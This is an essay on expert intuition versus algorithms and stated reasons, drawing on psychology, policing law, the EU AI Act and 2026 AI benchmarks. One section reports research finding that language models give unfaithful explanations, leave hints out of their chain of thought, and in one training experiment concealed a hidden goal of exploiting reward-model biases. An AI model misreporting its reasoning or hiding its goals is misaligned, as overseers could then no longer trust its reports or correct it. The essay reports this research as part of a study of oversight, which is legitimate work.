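Kahneman and Klein say their sharpest remaining differences are emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts humbled, and Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures going wrong. They also had different hunches about how often intuition fails.

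Klein's side compares professionals with the best of their colleagues, while Kahneman's side compares them with the best available model. This difference matters more than their tastes, because a clinician can be better than all her colleagues and still worse than a formula. The two camps could then agree on every fact about her and disagree about whether she is an expert.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that lenders were right to replace loan officers' judgement with algorithms, and that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement. They also agreed that an algorithm needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. But organisations that introduce algorithms often meet resistance and unexpected problems. Kahneman usually saw these as obstacles to overcome, while Klein saw them as reasons to doubt formal methods.

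They expected algorithms to do much better than people in two different situations. One is when cues are weak, because people struggle to detect them and use them consistently. The other is when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Otherwise, they thought, people with enough practice and rapid feedback would find any simple, valid cues that existed. The algorithms they had in mind were mostly simple formulas, which are easier for people to match than the machines of 2026.

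### Diagnosis in 2026

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a comparison of doctors with MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of physicians. Each case began with a short summary. The doctor or the system then had to ask for further findings and order tests. Another AI model revealed only what they requested. The main set was 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 22% on their own and in 36% with textbooks and online references.

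These cases fall between chaotic and almost perfectly predictable. Each has an established answer that the right questions can uncover, but most doctors will have met few cases like it. They lacked the chance to learn, and the improvement from 22% to 36% with references suggests that some of what they lacked was information. An AI system can learn from far more written cases than any doctor could see. The result fits the two conditions well, although Kahneman and Klein did not predict it.

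The system also outscored the physicians, 80% to 47%, on a set of more typical emergency cases. This result is harder to reconcile with their view, because doctors ought to have had practice at such cases. But the doctors were questioning a simulator and could not see a patient, so they lacked the kind of cue that the neonatal nurses called the "look of the baby". The test measured reasoning from written findings, and a doctor's bedside intuition might do better or worse. EconoTimes notes that the study compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

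### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting offers a cleaner comparison, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

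| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

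ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. On its index, a forecaster who called every question 50-50 would score 50, and an infallible one would score 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 on average. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Even so, these scores are well above 50, though far from 100, which means that near-term world events offer valid cues that both people and machines can learn to use.

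None of this changes the verdict on long-range forecasting, because the 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were about events that would be settled between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which disputes that AI has caught up, makes the same point about Metaculus's questions, though the company sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer. According to Harford, AI systems also predict interest rate decisions only as well as the market does, which is roughly what one would expect if market prices already contain most of the available information.

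Good forecasters can also fail when the environment is changing. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One bad forecast proves little, but repeated underestimates suggest that cues which worked in the past had stopped working. It will take decades to find out whether any human or AI forecaster can predict events decades ahead.

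## The view that a judgement must come with stated reasons

On the third view, people who have to act on a judgement, or live with it, are entitled to reasons they can examine. A good track record is a reason to trust an expert in general, but it doesn't show which of her judgements are wrong. If a doctor is right 95 times in 100, the five patients she misdiagnoses can't learn from her record that she was wrong about them.

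Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and says it's because she missed two payments in March. She can use her records to show that she didn't, or admit that she did and argue that two missed payments in ten years shouldn't count for so much. If the bank's rule is bad, whoever wrote it can answer for it. But if a loan officer refuses her only because he had a bad feeling about her, she has nothing to correct, and if the feeling was wrong, he can still say it was sincere.

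### The detective's hunch

One afternoon in October 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. He had been a policeman for 39 years and had patrolled that part of the city for 30 of them, but he could not say exactly what first drew his eye. "They didn't look right to me at the time," he testified. He watched them from a shop entrance. The men took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in, and then conferring. They made about a dozen trips, and a third man briefly joined them. After 10 to 12 minutes, McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery. He followed them, patted them down, and found revolvers on two of the three.

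His search led to the best-known legal statement of the third view, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). The Court ruled that an officer who intrudes on someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify the intrusion. Neither "inarticulate hunches" nor the officer's good faith was enough. A judge had to be able to review the decision afterwards and ask whether the facts the officer had at the time would have persuaded a reasonably cautious person.

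The Court upheld McFadden's search because his hunch had only made him watch, and he had facts he could describe by the time he laid hands on anyone. The Court accepted that each of those facts might be innocent by itself, but it allowed an officer to interpret what he sees in the light of his experience. Under the ruling, an officer may start an inquiry on a suspicion he can't explain, as long as he has facts to justify any search that follows. Gathering those facts takes time, though, and the fire officer who ordered his men out of the burning house had less than a minute.

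*Terry* can't show how often such suspicions are right. Courts mostly hear about searches that found something, because a person who is searched and released has no evidence to exclude from a trial.

### How often the officers were right

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, used New York police records to study about 290,000 stops from 2011 and 2012 in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. The officers found a weapon in 3% of these stops, usually a knife.

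Many of the stops could have been well founded even though the average was only 3%. To check, Goel and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 earlier stops, using only information the officers had recorded and could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time, the person's age and build, and the reasons for suspicion. They then estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each later stop. The chance was below 1% in 43% of those stops.

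The model was well calibrated, so officers found weapons in fewer than 1% of the stops it rated below 1%. In those stops, officers may have noticed things that the form had no box for, but these were not much help in finding weapons.

Officially, none of these stops was based on a hunch, because officers had to record a reason on a form, with options such as "furtive movements", "suspicious bulge" and "high crime area". In a 2013 court case against the city, an analysis of which recorded reasons could legally justify a stop classified only 5% of stops as unreasonable. The judge thought the analysis was too lenient. It covered stops of every kind, so the 5% can't be compared directly with the 43%. But a reason can clearly pass as a legal justification and still be almost worthless as a sign that someone is armed. Goel and colleagues also cite evidence that officers followed "scripts of suspicion"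 when they filled in the forms.

The forms could hide racial bias as well as carelessness. Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped on suspicion of carrying one, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the black people. Much of the difference came from where the stops took place. But the model estimated that the rate for white people stopped in otherwise identical circumstances to the black people would have been 3.8%, still about one and a half times as high. Officers seem to have needed less evidence to stop someone who was black, which they would not have written on the form.

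New York also tried a stronger form of giving reasons than ticking a box. On 5 March 2013 the police department suddenly ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of why they had made each stop. Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, found that the share of stops for suspected weapons that produced a weapon rose at once from about 3.5%, by between 1 and 5 percentage points depending on the statistical method. Officers found about as many weapons as before while stopping far fewer people, by some estimates over 100 fewer a day.

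This is good evidence that demanding reasons can improve decisions. Stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without any such improvement, so stopping fewer people was not enough by itself. But the six officers Mummolo interviewed mostly talked about being watched, and one remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." The order may have worked because officers feared having to defend a weak stop, not because writing helped them think. Mummolo also found no evidence that the order closed the racial gap, and could not rule out that it led to officers finding fewer weapons in later years.

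### What European law will ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has its own version of the demand, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

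- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

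Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to know why the system produced a particular output. Someone who had learned from experience where a system tends to fail, and had the authority to overrule it, could satisfy most of the list. That is closer to Kahneman and Klein's view than to the one in *Terry*. (A separate provision, Article 86, gives people affected by some decisions a right to an explanation.)

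Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

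### Stated reasons and real causes

The main reply to the third view is that people's stated reasons are often not what caused their judgements. If so, a listener who demands reasons may get only a plausible story.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic case for the view that people often can't accurately report the reasons for their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered.

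Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by consulting a shared theory of what usually causes them. In another study, students read a job applicant's file and rated her, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The students' accounts of how each detail had affected their ratings closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file. For most of the ratings, neither matched the real effects. The students' accounts were accurate only for their ratings of her intelligence, probably because everyone knows which details are supposed to bear on intelligence.

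The stockings experiment is weaker than it looks. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that position may have influenced the shoppers' choice indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and thought the last pair was the best made, then "it was better made" was a true report of why they chose it. They were wrong about the stockings and didn't know what had misled them, but they may have been right about their own reasoning.

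Choice blindness experiments avoid this difficulty. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the swaps they later claimed to have noticed are included.

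Many participants then explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually picked wore none, so this could not have been why he chose her. The researchers also compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones and found no difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were, so a listener could not have told the invented reasons from the others.

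The reasons people gave for their real choices may still have been true, since a person can give true reasons most of the time and still invent one when tricked. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little to most people. But in a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, the same thing happened with moral opinions. The researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey, and 69% of the participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

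None of the people in these experiments were experts. An accountant who applies a written rule probably knows that she is applying it. The experiments are more worrying for judgements that come without reasons, because an expert who has to give reasons for one will be tempted to take them from a textbook, as the students took theirs from common sense.

### When describing something makes recognition worse

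Asking for reasons might also damage the judgement. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report published in 2014. When participants wrote a description of the robber straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, doing so reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him and saw the lineup soon afterwards, it reduced them by 16 points. So the effect is real, but smaller than the original result and heavily dependent on timing. The drop may not reflect a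 loss of skill, because the robber was in every lineup and the experiment could not distinguish people who had become worse at recognising him from people who had become more reluctant to pick anyone.

Faces are unusually hard to put into words, and a nurse who explains her worry about a baby may not judge any worse for doing so. Still, an easy precaution is to record an expert's judgement before asking her to explain it.

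### The same gap in AI systems

Language models also give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for following part of the computation inside one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one process estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

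Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. This is much like Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, except that people draw their explanations from common sense and the model drew its from human writing.

In a harder problem, which involved the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the addition, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. They may have missed a calculation that did happen, whereas for the addition they found one that was different from the one Claude described.

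Researchers can also test a model's explanations without looking inside it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions the hint. Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Later papers summarise the results differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports disclosure rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts them below 20%. By either account, the models often failed to mention a hint that had influenced their answer. Models trained to reason at length do seem to disclose such influences more often than others. In a test described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary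 models, though the test used only one type of hint.

The problem also appears without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the supporting arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. The paper's own method also found cases where the written reasoning omitted an important part of the decision.

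A model's written reasoning sometimes reflects how it reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a model's likely final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could read the answer long before a reader could tell it from the text. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. When a model changed course in writing, its internal state had usually shifted too. This is moderately good news for overseers, who most need an explanation when a question is hard.

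Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for late-2026 models. The tests still show that fluent, correct-looking reasoning is not enough to establish how a model got its answer.

### Justifying a judgement and explaining it

A stated reason can justify a judgement without explaining how anyone came to make it. Carrying the 1 proves that 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude didn't add them that way. Similarly, McFadden may have been reacting to something about the men's posture that he never became aware of. The Court could still ask whether a dozen trips past one shop window justified a search, because that question is about the facts, not about how he became suspicious.

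For this purpose, a reason is good if the listener can check the facts and see that they support the conclusion, so the experiments on stockings and faces aren't relevant. "Furtive movements" is a poor reason because a judge who wasn't there can do neither. An AI system's argument may also fail because it is too long for anyone to take in, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be.

The real cause of a judgement matters when the listener wants to predict what the same judge will do next, or to know whether the judge is acting in good faith. A police officer who stops black people on weaker evidence may be able to give a respectable reason for each stop. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score an AI's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. Similarly to the officer's case, an overseer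 who could only read the model's stated reasons might have found nothing wrong with any of them, but the researchers found signs of the goal in its internal activity. Uncovering a real cause requires looking inside the system, comparing many decisions, or changing one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes.

Strictly requiring reasons would also mean rejecting good judgements. The neonatal nurses were often worried about a baby before they could say why, and a hospital that ignored them until they could explain would have treated some infections late. *Terry* suggests a sensible compromise in which an unexplained alarm can be enough for a blood test, which is cheap and does little harm if the nurse is wrong, while a riskier treatment should wait for findings that a doctor can examine. But this only works if a closer look turns up something people can put into words. Whether it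 usually does depends on whether people can learn rules they can't state.

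## Whether people learn rules they cannot state

Nobody has a full list of what an experienced nurse has learned, so we can't tell how much she leaves out when she explains a judgement. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, and having participants study strings of letters that followed it. Dienes and Scott later used the same kind of task to separate knowing that a string fits the grammar from knowing why it fits.

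### An artificial grammar, step by step

An artificial grammar works like a set of rooms. In each room a person may write one of a few letters, and the letter she writes decides which room she goes to next. This example is smaller than the grammars in the experiments:

| Room | What she may do there |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Write M and go to room 2, or write V and go to room 3 |
| 2 | Write T and stay in room 2, or write V and go to room 4 |
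| 3 | Write X and go to room 2 |
| 4 | Write R and go to room 3, or stop |

She can produce VXTV. V takes her to room 3, X takes her to room 2, T keeps her there, and V takes her to room 4, where she stops. MVRXV is also legal. M takes her to room 2, V to room 4, R to room 3, X back to room 2, and V to room 4 again. MXTV is illegal, because M takes her to room 2 and she can't write X there.

Reber's participants memorised legal strings and did not find out that there were rules until they had to sort new strings. They got 69% right, against 50% for guessing, according to *Implicit learning*, a review of the field by Dienes and Berry (1997). Many later experiments confirmed that people do better than chance.

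Even people with amnesia can sort new strings. In a 1992 study, amnesic patients sorted 63% correctly and healthy people sorted 67%. The patients were clearly worse at recognising the strings they had studied, getting 62% right compared with 72% for healthy people. Sorting new strings therefore seems to depend less on consciously remembering the old ones than recognising them does.

### How much people can pass on

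In 1989 Robert Mathews and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge people can put into words. Their participants sorted strings for 800 trials and found out each time whether they were right. Every ten trials they gave complete instructions for doing the task. Other people, who had not seen the training strings, then tried to follow the instructions. They did much better than chance and improved as the instructions got better, but they never caught up with the original participants.

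The followers may have misread good instructions. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, avoided this problem by calculating how well each participant's stated rules would do if someone applied them perfectly. Participants had sorted 63% of the strings correctly, and Dienes and Berry report that the participants' stated rules would have scored 53%. On these figures, people could put into words less than a quarter of their advantage over guessing.

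But the researchers also asked participants about isolated parts of strings, such as which letters could follow a given beginning. Those answers were enough to account for how well people had sorted. Like the neonatal nurses, the participants reported much more when asked specific questions than when simply asked to explain.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used a different kind of task to compare what people could do with what they could report. In one version, participants tried to keep a simulated sugar factory's output at a target. On each turn, they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. Output depended on the previous output as well as on the number of workers, so participants who hit the target by luck couldn't stay there by repeating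 the same number.

With practice, the managers got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Teaching them the principles improved their answers but not their control. When the researchers asked how they controlled the factory, many protested that they couldn't put it into words.

A later study by William Stanley and colleagues suggests that people who can't explain a new skill may become able to explain it later. At regular intervals, participants gave instructions for a newcomer. The instructions began to help only about four blocks of trials after the participants' own performance had improved.

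The factory result has a simpler explanation. A manager could do well by remembering particular situations and what had worked in them, as if consulting a look-up table, without knowing the general principle. In 1989 Pierre-Jean Marescaux and colleagues asked managers how many workers they would employ in various situations. The managers did better when the target was the one they had practised with and the situation came from their own session, and they did badly when the researchers made up the situation at random. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey later found that people did no better than chance on situations they had not met.

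So most of these managers probably had no rule, even an unconscious one. Good managers were also at a disadvantage on the questionnaire, because they kept the factory near its target and so saw fewer of the situations that the questions covered.

### Two tests of unawareness

Being unable to state a rule is not the same as being unaware of knowing anything. Psychologists have two standard tests for the second condition:

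- **The guessing criterion.** People say they are only guessing, but they are right more often than chance.
- **The zero-correlation criterion.** People are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Augusto quotes a grammar experiment that seemed to satisfy both. When participants said they were literally guessing, they were right 65% of the time, and their confidence had no detectable relationship to their accuracy. But the reported statistics imply that the 65% figure came from only about ten people, whose scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval runs from just over 50% to about 80%, so the true figure could have been barely better than chance. In Dienes and Scott's larger experiment, which is a better guide, guesses were right only 57% of the time.

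How people study also affects how well they know when they are right. In 1992 Clive Chan had some people memorise strings and others search them for rules. The two groups sorted new strings equally well, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 among the memorisers and 0.54 among the rule-searchers. The rule-searchers would be much more useful to someone relying on their answers, because their confidence would help that person decide which ones to accept.

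David Shanks and Mark St. John thought researchers were too quick to infer unawareness. In 1994 they proposed two criteria for a test of awareness. The information criterion requires the test to ask about the knowledge people actually used. Questions about the principles of the sugar factory fail this criterion if the managers were remembering situations instead. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open-ended request for an explanation fails this criterion because people leave out hunches they barely trust. After reviewing the research, Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning.

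Dienes and Berry largely agree about what specific questions can bring out, but they reply that people who answer correctly while believing they are guessing still don't know that they know, which is close to what most of us mean by "unconscious". Much of this dispute is about what that word means. Someone who needs an expert's reasons can accept both positions, because an expert may be conscious of fragments of knowledge that she would never think to mention.

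### Rules or fragments?

The information criterion raises the question of whether the participants in Reber's own experiments had learned the grammar at all. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave some people 20 legal strings to study and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The second group could hardly have learned the rules, since they had never seen a whole string. Yet the two groups judged new strings equally well, leaving aside strings that were illegal because of their first or last letter.

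The string MVXTV shows how knowing pairs differs from knowing the rules. It is illegal in the small grammar above because MV leads to room 4, where X can't be written. But its four pairs, MV, VX, XT and TV, all occur in the legal strings MVRXV and VXTV. Someone who had learned only pairs would therefore accept MVXTV, while someone who had learned the rules would reject it. When Perruchet and Pacteau tested people on strings with legal pairs in the wrong places, they did extremely poorly, though still better than chance. In a third experiment, people consciously recognised the legal pairs well enough for that knowledge to account for their scores on the usual sorting task.

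People who study whole strings learn more than which pairs of letters occur in them. Some researchers have trained people on strings made of one set of letters and tested them on strings that follow the same grammar with different letters. People who studied whole strings can still do better than chance, but people who studied only pairs cannot. The first group must have learned something about the pattern of a whole string, such as where letters repeat. They do worse with the new letters than with the original ones, however, so much of what they know is tied to the letters they saw.

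### How small samples make people look unaware

In many studies, researchers conclude that people are unaware of what they learned because a test found no awareness. Testing too few people can easily produce that result. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in research on contextual cuing. In these experiments, people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some layouts repeat, and people get faster at finding the T in those layouts than in new ones. At the end, they try to tell the repeated layouts from new ones or to guess where a missing T would have been. If they do no better than chance, the researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

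Vadillo and colleagues collected 73 such studies, with 181 statistical analyses of awareness. In 78.5% of the analyses, people did not score significantly differently from chance, but this is not good evidence that they were unaware. If nobody had been aware of anything, only about 5% of the analyses should have been significant, and 21.5% were. Publication bias is an unlikely explanation, because significant results were more common in studies with longer awareness tests, and probably in those with more participants too.

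Where the studies gave enough detail, Vadillo and colleagues estimated the average size of the awareness effect at 0.31. That means that the average score was above chance by 0.31 of a standard deviation. The median sample was 16 people. The chance that such a study would detect the effect, known as its statistical power, can be worked out roughly by hand:

1. Multiply the effect by the square root of the sample size to get the test statistic that the study should expect: 0.31 × √16 = 1.24.
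2. With 16 people, a standard two-tailed test calls a result significant only if the statistic is above about 2.13.
3. The study therefore needs a result about 0.89 higher than it should expect, which will happen by luck only about one time in five. The more exact figure is 21%.

So about 79% of such studies would report no awareness even though their participants had some, which is almost exactly the proportion found in the literature. With 84 people, the expected statistic would be 0.31 × √84 = 2.84, well above the threshold of about 1.99, and the power would be 80%.

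Looking only at participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, as some researchers do, doesn't avoid the problem. Vadillo and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 people in whom a single memory affected both search speed and the awareness score, with separate random noise added to each. On average these people found the T 100 milliseconds faster in repeated layouts. Noise lowered some people's awareness scores to chance or below, and they were still about 70 milliseconds faster on average, although the simulation contained no separate unconscious memory.

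Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning in these experiments was conscious. Their evidence shows that participants as a group were aware of something, but it doesn't show that this awareness explains all of the gain in speed. In an analysis that could support either awareness or its absence, most of the individual results slightly favoured no awareness, and none favoured it strongly.

The zero-correlation test has the same weakness, since it also relies on a failure to find something as evidence. A study of ten people could easily miss a relationship between confidence and accuracy as small as the one Dienes and Scott found with 80. The guessing criterion is safer in this respect because it requires a positive result, but it depends on people not saying "guess" when they have a faint hunch.

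### What later studies found

Jurchiș (2022), in *Unconscious knowledge of rewards guides instrumental behaviors via conscious judgments*, tested 211 people, far more than most earlier researchers had. The participants memorised strings from two grammars, but won points only for correctly remembering strings from one of them. They then had to choose which of two new strings would bring a reward and say what each choice was based on.

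| Basis of the choice | Share of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition or familiarity | 53% | 54.1% |
| Rule or conscious memory | 31% | 52.7% |
| Guess | 16% | 48.7% |

Only the choices that people attributed to intuition or familiarity were reliably better than chance. When people had no such feeling, their knowledge of the grammar apparently didn't help them. Jurchiș concludes that unconscious knowledge can guide choices only by producing conscious judgements.

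If that is right, an expert's judgment may be useful when it comes with a feeling the expert can't explain, but not when the expert has no inkling at all. But the evidence is not strong. The gap between intuitions and guesses could have arisen by chance (p = 0.067), and 54% accuracy is of little practical use. The result also conflicts with Dienes and Scott's experiment, in which guesses were more accurate than chance. Jurchiș's participants had a harder task, linking a grammar to a reward, which may be why they learned so little.

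Research on language has found something similar. In *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, Williams and Xue (2024) taught English speakers four invented words for "the", two for near things and two for far things. The researchers did not tell them that the choice within each pair depended on whether the noun referred to a living thing. Participants who never noticed this rule still chose the right word more often than chance in new sentences. They did so when they reported using intuition or memory, but not when they said they were guessing. Williams and Xue also reviewed earlier experiments on the same rule and found none in which guesses were significantly better than chance.

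Their participants may not have learned the rule even unconsciously. The pattern of right answers was consistent with a feeling that a new phrase resembled ones they had already seen. A person who remembers "gi dog" might feel that "gi bees" sounds right without grouping dogs and bees as living things.

Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, tried to measure learning without asking participants for any judgement. Participants clicked on a series of three items as quickly as they could, and the first item often predicted the last. If they had learned this pattern, they should have clicked faster on the last item when it was predictable. Three experiments found little sign of this learning, although earlier studies with similar tasks had. This is evidence against the task more than against unconscious learning, because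 testing whether learning needs awareness requires participants who have learned something. The first experiment also had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a small effect.

### Rules that exposure does not teach

If people mostly learn fragments and remembered examples, they should struggle with rules that neither can capture. Mathews and colleagues tested one such rule in a 1989 study. Each string had eight letters, and each letter in the first half determined the letter in the same position in the second half. T required X, P required C, and V required S, so TPPVXCCS was legal. People who only held the strings in memory scored close to chance on new ones. Those who knew there were rules and tried to correct faulty strings did better, and people who did the memory task first and then the correction task did best.

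Looking for a rule doesn't always help. In a later experiment by Berry and Broadbent, people tried to control how friendly a simulated person was. Advice to work out how the simulated person responded helped when the response depended on their latest move, but made them do worse when it depended on the move before that. An expert may learn some patterns better by handling cases, and miss others until she looks for them deliberately.

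The best evidence that people can learn abstract structure without being able to state it comes from grammars that resemble real languages. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* (Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes, 2012) used invented sentences with clauses inside other clauses, as in "the dog who chased the cat barked", where "dog" goes with "barked" despite the words between them. People learned relations between classes of words, even over long distances, and not only which words tended to occur together. This knowledge was unconscious by the study's measures of awareness. But the participants had spoken a language with such sentences since childhood, and people may learn unfamiliar kinds of structure less easily.

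## Whether feedback alone can train a reliable eye

People in artificial grammar experiments typically sort about 65% of new strings correctly. By contrast, some hatcheries required 99% accuracy from the workers who sorted newly hatched chicks by sex, even though these workers could not always say how they did it. Egg producers want to remove males immediately because they eat feed but lay no eggs, and the comb that identifies a cockerel appears only about a month after hatching. Philosophers often use the chick sexer as an example of someone who knows without having reasons. The example is also relevant to training because sexers are said to have learned almost entirely from feedback.

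### How the sexers learned

For centuries, poultry keepers had no way to tell the sex of a day-old chick by looking. The Japanese found one in the late 1920s and showed it to American hatcheries in 1934. The sexer squeezes the chick to open its vent and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had done this full-time for an average of 24 years. They said that at their best they sorted about 960 chicks an hour and got 99.4% right.

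They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. They estimated that it took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years of sexing about a million birds a year to reach their best.

These figures are recollections, but sexers had good reason to know their own accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97% of the time would have lost money. Other sexers would look at a doubtful bird, and if they disagreed, they cut it open and checked its sex organs. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, these conditions were nearly ideal, with a valid cue, an enormous amount of practice, and a quick answer that nobody could dispute.

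### One minute of instruction

Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges, while the female one is flat or curves inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some of the other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could state part of what they knew.

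To find out how much of the skill this one difference explained, the researchers asked students and academics with no experience to judge 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet on where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Everyone judged the same pictures again in a new order, without ever being told whether they had been right.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
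|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out how often each group got each picture right. The correlation between the novices' results and the professionals' was 0.21 before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards, which means that the novices now struggled with the same pictures as the professionals. This is better evidence than the average scores, since people could reach a similar average by using a different cue.

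Much of what the sexers knew could therefore be put into words, although an outsider had to find them, as with the neonatal nurses. But a minute of reading isn't enough to make someone a chick sexer. Novices were instructed to study the pictures carefully, whereas a sexer has half a second with a live bird in her hand. She can also squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. All five professionals misjudged one photograph in which a female bead appeared to bulge.

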